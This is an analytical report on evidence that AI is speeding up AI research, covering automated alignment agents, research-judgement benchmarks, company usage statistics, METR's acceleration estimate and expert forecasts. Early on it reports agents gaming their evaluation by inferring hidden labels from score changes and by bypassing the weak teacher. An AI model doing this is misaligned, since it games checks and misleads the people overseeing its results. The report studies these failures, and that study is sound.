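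Wen and colleagues therefore tried the agents' methods elsewhere. The best one also worked on mathematics and programming data, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When they moved one of the leading methods from small models to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a point, which was within the noise and so did not demonstrate an improvement. They suspect they set it up badly, because they tried only one simple way of getting the larger model's opinions.

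The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. They changed a single answer, resubmitted, and inferred the hidden label from the change in score. On programming problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked, bypassing the weak teacher. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattering the user's opinions and giving in to prompts designed to defeat safety training. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each proposed method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the researchers threw out any method that significantly damaged the model's general ability.

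The scoring made it hard to do well by improving on only one benchmark. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise a method's score, which was the geometric mean of the share of the gap it closed on each. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, though its ordinary average would be 53%. The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

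For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On resistance to jailbreaks, for example, the agents closed 67% of the gap, compared with 10% for the best human idea. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability.

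The agents had an advantage in this comparison. They tried about 150 methods per failure and reported the best, while the researchers could not see how their ideas performed and revise them. Chen and colleagues decline to call it a direct comparison for that reason. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports a larger difference for deception, 85% for the agents against 20% for the researchers, but the human figure there appears to be an average over the ideas. The best human idea closed at least half of the gap. The experiment is better evidence that agents can search cheaply, at about $4 an hour, than that they have better ideas than people.

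In Chen and colleagues' study, 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea had similar results to 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. But in the earlier study, giving each agent a different broad direction helped, because agents without one converged on a few familiar approaches. Before the search began, people in both studies still had to pick the problem, build the benchmarks and check that a better score would mean better behaviour. Wen and colleagues expect this work to become the bottleneck in alignment research.

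Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. A weaker model can evidently do useful work on a stronger one. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced these figures, so they don't show whether the improved model would behave as well outside the audit.

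### A paper from start to finish

In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (*Nature*, 2026), Lu, Lu and colleagues describe a single system that thought of an idea, wrote the code, ran the experiments and wrote the paper. With the organisers' agreement, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions might come from AI but not which ones. One paper scored high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned.

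This shows that an AI system can complete every stage at least once, well enough to pass for modest human work. But workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conferences do, people chose the three papers from a larger set, and two of the three failed. Reviewers also mostly judge the paper as written and do not rerun experiments. Chan and colleagues call the result an early proof of concept, which seems right.

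### Judging ideas

A company with thousands of automated researchers would need a way to choose among their proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could do this for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher had a confident and clear preference, and the model has to predict that preference.

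Other researchers agreed with the preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 was at the edge of that range. Every other model was inside it, including Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, two of the newest models tested, so this kind of judgement does not seem to improve automatically as models get better at other things.

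Some of the errors look correctable. Models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

The human standard is weaker than 77% suggests. Before discussion, and with no filtering for confidence, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have worked. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers in *TASTE* (2026) had only about ten minutes for each proposal and that Fable 5 used very little computation, so neither had given a considered opinion. A low score therefore means that a model disagrees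 with experts' quick judgements, which may be wrong.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave a model pairs of published research ideas and asked which idea in each pair had performed better on a benchmark. They had trained the model on about 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search the literature. On ideas about language processing, it was right 64% of the time, compared with 49% for human experts. On the full set of test pairs, it was right 77% of the time. Models without this training did no better than chance. Neither did the experts, so beating them was not difficult, and the test covered only ideas whose success a benchmark could measure. Still, the study suggests that models can learn some kinds of research judgement from a record of what worked.

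Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, found still stronger results for choosing experiments. The model being tested designs an experiment, a separate AI programmer carries it out, and the model uses the result to decide what to try next. Using a separate programmer prevents a model's good coding from hiding bad decisions. Sherburn measured how much compute each model needed to match the best expert attempt on eight tasks. The experts used 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5 needed, and the model's work cost about a thirtieth as much as theirs. The 95% interval for the compute advantage is wide (1.15 to 4.37) because there were so few tasks.

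Measured by compute saved, the best models' advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But this acceleration disappears when Sherburn measures final scores instead, so the evidence for the level the models have reached is stronger than the evidence that their progress has sped up.

TasteVal fixes the research problem in advance, so it doesn't test deciding what is worth studying, which looks harder for models. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. The test rewards predicting what people will do, however, so a truly original proposal would also score badly. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research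 My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions. One scholar in another field is weak evidence about AI research, but this result also suggests that choosing questions is harder for models.

### Helping people

AI can also speed up research by helping the people who do it. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with it. The sample was small, the tools are now old, and newcomers to a project might have gained more. The programmers' error in estimating AI's effect is the result that has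 lasted best, and it is a reason for caution about any survey that asks people how much AI helps them.

In METR's follow-up, which began later in 2025, returning participants took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though both uncertainty ranges included no effect. By then, many programmers did not want to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others withheld the tasks for which they most wanted it. The trial therefore probably missed much of AI's benefit, and METR decided to change its design. Researchers may never again be able to run a simple comparison in which half of the work is done without AI.

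SWE-bench is a benchmark of real software faults that uses automated tests to decide whether a repair succeeded. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (Whitfill, Wu and colleagues, 2026), project maintainers reviewed AI repairs that had passed the tests and would have rejected about half. The repairs came from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025, which had no chance to respond to criticism as a human contributor would. Later agents may do better, but the test score overstated how much usable work these agents had done.

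### Would weak judgement block the loop or slow it?

The agents do best when they quickly get a score that measures what people want. They are getting good at choosing the next experiment within a problem, but are still weak at choosing the problem and at noticing when a good score means little. Cunningham and colleagues list this kind of "lack of taste" as one reason human labour could become a bottleneck.

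As long as people supply the judgement that agents lack, this weakness would slow a feedback loop but not block it. Some of the measures that matter most for AI progress are easy to state, such as the compute needed to train a model to a given level. People can make reducing that compute the goal and leave most of the search to agents. Bottlenecks of the kind Thorstad describes would still limit the gain. If experiments took up 80% of a team's time and agents did them a hundred times faster, the team would be only about five times faster, or nine times if AI also halved the time spent choosing problems and checking results. At that point, small improvements in judgement would help more than large improvements in running experiments. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would hold progress back.

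Running many small experiments can partly replace good judgement. Trying 150 methods for half an hour each, as Chen and colleagues' agents did, takes only 75 chip-hours, so a poor idea wastes just half a chip-hour. If each trial took 10,000 chip-hours, the same search would need 1.5 million, and the choice of what to try would matter much more. *TastyBench* gives this reason for treating research taste as a multiplier on compute. Weak judgement would therefore hurt most in the large experiments that some algorithmic advances seem to require.

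In a loop with no people in it, the AI would have to invent new goals once the old benchmarks stopped being useful, and recognise when its successors were exploiting a score instead of improving. The experiments so far give little reason to think current systems could do this reliably. A company could still try running such a loop, and the errors might be hard to see. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that automated alignment research could convince people that a dangerous system was safe even if no AI was trying to deceive them. The loop might then keep running despite poor judgement, and get faster on its own measures, while nobody could tell whether the results were sound.

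## What AI companies report about their own use of AI in research

The leading AI companies already use agents in their own research, with people choosing the direction, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to publish figures on the results. Unlike most experiments, the figures cover real work, but there is no control group, so nobody knows what OpenAI, for example, would have achieved in the same months without agents. If it also had more chips, or its staff moved to different kinds of work, those changes may explain part of any improvement. The companies also chose what to count, did most of the counting themselves and make money from the products they were measuring.

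OpenAI divides its November figures into inputs to research (such as agents and chips), the research process, and outputs (more capable models). An increase at one stage may not lead to an increase at the next. Agents can run all night without producing useful code, and a successful experiment may not improve the next model. Companies can measure inputs quite precisely, but there is much less evidence on outputs, which matter most for the claim about speed.

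### Money and working time

At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of coding agents. OpenAI reported in September that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices customers pay. By October the median was $2,400 a day, and the heaviest tenth of users each used $23,000 or more a day. "Researcher" here covers everyone in the research organisation, including managers and the people who build its infrastructure.

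Until June, OpenAI's agents worked fewer total hours than its research staff. By mid-August, they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that in October each researcher's agents worked 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. If people work five days a week, that is about eight agent workdays per human workday. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

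However, an hour of an agent's time is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's. An agent that repeats a failed fix for eight hours overnight still adds eight hours to the total. These figures show that staff find agents worth running, but they don't measure how much the agents achieve.

OpenAI tried to measure the value of AI agents by asking staff what they would give up for three months to keep them. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. The Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports 101 respondents. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the first answer implies that six people with agents do as much as ten without, which makes each person about 1.7 times as productive. People report much larger gains when asked simply how much faster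 they work. But the trade was hypothetical, and staff who have reorganized their work around agents would lose more by giving them up than they gained by adopting them.

### What the agents finish

OpenAI estimated that agents working unaided succeeded at 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March, and at 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. By type of task, agents' success rate was highest for monitoring training runs (79%), followed by answering technical questions (72%), launching training runs (35%), and building environments for training and testing models (29%). It was lowest for writing code to run finished models (25%).

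Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released its Gemini Argon model, as Naam notes, but the chart covers only one period, so it doesn't show a trend.

"Unaided" is an important condition. OpenAI's September report, which covered January to July, also counted tasks as successful when a person had stepped in. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the most recent six months involved at least one intervention. That may be fine for a manager who can check on an agent every hour, but in a loop without people, nobody could step in.

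OpenAI warns that part of the rise could come from a change in what staff delegate. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on tasks that involve code for running models. If staff notice what works and shift from an equal mix to three quarters monitoring, the overall rate rises from 52% to about 66% without any improvement in the agents. Changes in delegation can also hide progress, because people who come to trust an agent start giving it vaguer and harder work. Comparing tasks of similar length removes only some of this effect, since two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

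For the September report, an AI classifier went through records of agents' sessions, estimated how long a person would have needed to do the same work, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was unclear. If 40 of 100 sessions clearly succeeded, 40 clearly failed and 20 were unclear, the reported success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%.

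Anthropic uses Claude as the judge and counts a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. Anthropic reported in June that, by this measure, success on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session with a mistake that neither the user nor the judge noticed would count as a success. The AI judge on the Remote Labor Index made large errors of this kind, although code is usually easier to check than an architect's model. Because the companies use different definitions, comparing Anthropic's 76% with OpenAI's 46% doesn't show which company has the better agents.

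### Code and experiments

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there added eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

The two figures are also hard to reconcile. A fifth of eight is 1.6, so engineers would seem to be adding 1.6 times as many lines without Claude as they did in 2024, when they wrote nearly everything themselves. Yet one Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. The discrepancy arises partly because the lines not credited to Claude include automatically generated code and Anthropic's records miss some of Claude's work, so line counts are evidently a rough measure of who does what.

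Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, estimates that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. One of Anthropic's examples shows how time saved and value can differ. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic presents this as work that would not otherwise have happened, so the fixes, though useful, did not free up four years of an engineer's time for other work.

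The number of experiments researchers run is a closer measure of research progress than the number of lines of code they write. In August, OpenAI's active experimenters averaged more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But its available compute had also grown a great deal, and researchers with more chips would run more experiments even without agents. OpenAI's safety restrictions and pauses in training that summer also distorted the figures.

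Some of the better evidence comes from a modest measure, the number of requests for technical help that OpenAI researchers post in one of the main internal channels. That number has been falling. Several teams that used to hold sessions to help colleagues with failing experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel staffed by people. Agents therefore seem to have taken over much of this troubleshooting, which used to hold up research. It is harder to say how much faster the research now goes.

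### Leading the work

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tried to measure all of the company's AI research, not just its code. Anthropic used Slack messages and other work records to rate how much of each kind of work Claude did. The scale, designed by Epoch AI, runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the fourth of its five levels of involvement, AI "leads", which Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains as completing most of a task under human supervision. At the third, AI does large parts of the work under close direction.

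Claude led less than 1% of the work in February, 1% in March and 26% in August. It did at least large parts of the work in more than 90% of cases, but was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

The rise is striking, but a scale with steps can make a change look more sudden than it was. If Claude was already close to leading many kinds of work in the spring, a modest improvement could have moved them all past the threshold by August. The share of work AI leads also doesn't measure speed. If the 26% took no time at all and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 35% faster. Claude probably also speeds up some of the remaining work by helping with it, but the index does not show by how much. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having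 AI evaluate work done by AI.

### Who had the ideas

OpenAI asked researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. The researchers responsible for initial training credited people with every central idea for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said Codex had supplied key insights. Another had the main idea but found that it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

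These are a few people's recollections, and credit for an idea that emerged in conversation is hard to divide. Still, the answers are consistent with the experiments, in which agents were better at carrying out research than at choosing what to research, and with OpenAI's usage data, in which high-level planning is a tiny part of what agents write. One of the researchers who worked on initial training claimed to be better than the models at judging which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

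Anthropic has two internal tests that separate these abilities. In one, Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small model as much as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so the 52-fold speedup doesn't measure how much faster Anthropic's real training has become.

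The other test measures judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and had models suggest a next step based on the work up to that point. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The test suggests that models' judgement is improving, but not that it is better than a researcher's.

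### Is capability itself rising faster?

If agents are speeding up research, models should eventually improve faster. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability gained only 6 points a year.

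In another analysis, Epoch AI dates an earlier acceleration, of about 90%, to April 2024, when agents could do little research. Epoch doesn't name a single cause, but notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. The index can therefore bend upward for reasons other than AI doing research, so any new bend needs a separate argument about its cause.

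OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. This is about 17% faster than Epoch's trend, but the difference may not be meaningful because the two figures cover different periods and use different versions of the index. A 17% difference is small compared with an elevenfold increase in agents' working time, but new models take months to develop, and most of that increase came too late to affect the models in the trend.

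Anthropic's figures show a larger change, though its size depends on when the faster trend is assumed to have begun. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes two calculations that Anthropic published with Mythos Preview in April 2026. If the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, an 86% increase. If it began with Opus 4.6, growth more than quadrupled, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. The second calculation depends heavily on Mythos Preview, and one unusually good model isn't enough to establish a trend.

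The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's version of the index showed a 1.9-fold increase (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

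Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analytical choices gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Naam adds that Anthropic spent part of this time catching up with the leaders, which a company can do quickly without the whole field speeding up.

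Much of the case also rests on models the public has never used. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi concedes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace. That reading is much harder to defend when the unreleased models are included.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. On a simple reading, if a company went from making one year's worth of progress per year to making two, AI would account for about 0.8 of the extra year. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But companies can also spend more on staff, data and experiments, and Naam cites an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which rising inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis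 does not establish how much AI contributed.

Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but removing the evidence leaves readers relying on METR's judgement, and METR says that both its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to interpret much of it.

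Staff estimates are far higher than any measured gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people, Anthropic's researchers reported a median fourfold gain with Mythos Preview. By October, users of the best internal model put their gain at about twelvefold on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions. METR's own trial had also shown that programmers can badly misjudge AI's effect on their speed.

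Even if each person really worked twelve times as fast, the company would not progress twelve times as fast, because experiments still need chips. Anthropic estimated in the spring that staff would need roughly ten times the gain it had observed to double overall progress. Redwood Research disagreed in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and guessed that progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast. METR's finding that progress has roughly doubled makes Redwood's guess look closer than Anthropic's estimate, but only if staff were exaggerating and really work about five times as fast, which nobody has measured.

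Commercial interest could distort the published figures in either direction. Anthropic published its June report when it was valued at almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public (Fortune, 2026), and investors may like to hear that its models are speeding up its research. But a high figure can also be awkward for a company that has promised to treat rapid acceleration as a danger sign. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's private central estimate was just below two, and that its private report called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thinks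 the models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### What the index leaves out

Perplexity, another measure of output, gives a different history. It measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value is better. OpenAI published its figures for models that had completed only their initial training. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little by this measure, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable in use. Nearly all of the progress between them came from later training and from reasoning. Perplexity then improved greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. This fits a recent acceleration, but Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little text to test on.

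The Capabilities Index is also biased because it combines benchmarks whose answers are mostly easy to check. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. METR raises the same problem about its estimate for Anthropic, and adds that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. A doubling on well-specified tasks therefore doesn't rule out much slower progress in choosing research problems, and doesn't show that the acceleration has become self-sustaining.

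METR found no sign of a shortage of ideas, compute or data that would stop progress at Anthropic in the next twelve months. However, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR changed its mind about these obstacles several times during the assessment and has no confidence in that conclusion.

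## What researchers and forecasters expect

Anyone who forecasts a date for fully automated AI research has to judge how long the present speed-up will last and which obstacles will be overcome, because measurements of the speed-up don't provide a date. Well-informed people disagree widely on these judgments.

### Inside and outside the companies

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. They found seven through papers on self-improving AI or automated AI research, eight through workshops at leading machine-learning conferences, and ten through their own contacts and earlier interviewees' recommendations. Of the 25, seven worked at the leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry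 or at nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify every other risk. In 17 interviews, people feared that AI would develop faster than humans could understand or control it. Only two interviewees clearly rejected the idea of recursive self-improvement, though 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Field and colleagues had defined an intelligence explosion as exponential growth that eventually needs no human involvement. Their definition is stricter than this report's about the role of people, but looser about speed.

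The figure of 20 out of 25 can't be generalized to all AI researchers. Only one in seven of the people invited took part, and people who have written about a risk, or whose colleagues recommend them for having thought about it, probably take it more seriously than others do.

Seventeen expected companies or governments to reserve the strongest research systems increasingly for their own use. In a narrower count in the same paper, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected public release. Those who expected secrecy pointed out that a released model helps competitors and uses up scarce chips. Those who expected release thought companies would need the revenue. Anthropic now sells access to very strong models, but The Indian Express reports that it also finished training three unreleased ones between July and October 2026, and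 that these caused the acceleration METR described.

Most of the company researchers saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. People at the companies attributed this to experience. One had seen objections from two and four years earlier proved false, and others said their leaders encouraged discussion of the subject. Academics cited decades of broken promises about AI and a peer-review culture that rewards criticism. Sceptics added that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors.

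Each group also gave reasons to discount its own opinion. An academic said that anyone who raised the subject risked looking like a crackpot, and company researchers noted that believers tend to leave universities for the companies. These pressures help explain why the groups disagree, but they do not show who is right. The company researchers have predicted near-term progress well so far. One was planning on time horizons doubling every four months and thought it might take five doublings to reach 40 hours, which would have meant spring 2027. METR's tests put GPT-6 Astra at about 40 hours in November 2026. However, that forecast was about test results, and the academics' doubts were mainly about original ideas.

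### Dates that depend on the question

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). They asked some when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. The table gives the years by which researchers saw a 50% chance of each, along with the results of two earlier surveys.

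| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is essentially a set of tasks, so the two columns should be close, but in 2023 they were 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why, though the questions differed in two ways. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations followed questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

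The estimates also depended on the form of the answer. The date by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task was 34 years away when they assigned probabilities to fixed dates, but 17 years away when they assigned dates to fixed probabilities. Both questions cover physical work and require machines to be cheaper than people, so an AI could meet this report's definition of general AI long before it met the conditions in either question.

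Forecast dates for human-level AI have not moved steadily closer. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) describes a poll at a 2011 conference, where 35 people, 41% of those asked, gave a median date of 2050 for human-level machine intelligence. Five years after that poll, the researchers in Grace's survey gave a date more than a decade later for a similar milestone.

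Grace and colleagues also asked researchers about the argument that, once AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median researcher gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions two years after it could do every task, and a 60% chance after thirty years. Many researchers seem to find the argument plausible without expecting superintelligence to follow quickly.

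The main recent source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It regularly surveys experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (generalists with an outstanding record of prediction). The experts surveyed for *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert in April and May 2026 gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The experts' figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform the 90th percentile of professionals at 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation,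 at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

Results can be misreported even when the survey question is carefully worded. LEAP's organisers at first reported one result as a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. They had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. An expert who was sure that 23% would choose it, and that everyone else would choose something slower, would have answered 23% while seeing no chance of a majority for "rapid". *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* explains the difference, and an update to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) notes that the institute corrected its report.

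A pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* addresses the claim about speed more directly. Participants estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it would in six at the pace of 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% when they assumed that AI was better than human researchers at month-long projects.

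### How AI 2027 gets its dates

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast of a fast transition. Its authors belong to the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. In their story, AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence during 2027, mainly by automating AI research. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) explains that the story comes with numerical forecasts and that its authors thought many of the details individually unlikely. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the authors, gives Kokotajlo's median as 2028, a year later than the story, and compares the story to an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning that about four fifths of the possibilities were slower.

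As a comment on the blog Interconnects reconstructs the argument, the authors first estimate when AI will be able to do all of a company's research engineering. They then estimate how long people without AI would take to get from there to an AI that can do all of AI research, perhaps five years. They shorten that time because automated engineers would speed up the work. A fivefold speed-up throughout, for example, would reduce five years to one. Both the estimate for people without AI and the speed-up are largely judgements, since nobody has observed either.

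The authors originally relied on METR's time horizons to date automated coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they call this a method with "huge weaknesses", because it is unclear what time horizon would be long enough, or whether any would. They now prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Automation arrives when a company would sooner dismiss all its programmers than give up AI for coding, which they put at an uplift of about 20:

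months to wait = doubling time × log₂(19 ÷ (present uplift − 1))

In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months, which gives 21 months, or about May 2028. With an uplift of 1.2, near the upper end of METR's trial results, it would be 33 months. With an uplift of 2 and the 3.6-month doubling time suggested by staff surveys at Anthropic, it would be 15 months. The formula's inputs come mostly from unreliable self-reports.

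According to FutureSearch, a rival forecasting group that had expected slower progress, the AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the project's forecasters also began accounting for the time needed to train each new model, which made very fast transitions less likely in their forecast.

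The scenario's near-term predictions did fairly well. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found quantitative measures advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and by August they put the pace at 70% to 90% of the prediction. They were right about the automation of coding in early 2026 and roughly right about how far Chinese models would lag behind. They were wrong to expect China to merge its companies' AI projects by mid-2026, and they overestimated both the companies' security and the public's attention to AI.

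The 65% average includes a much lower figure for the most important measure, how much AI speeds up research. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the authors estimated this speed-up at only 17% of what they had predicted, and that benchmark scores and data centres accounted for much of the 65%. One of the authors replied that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the forecast. Naam finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents can do reliably grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than in the scenario.

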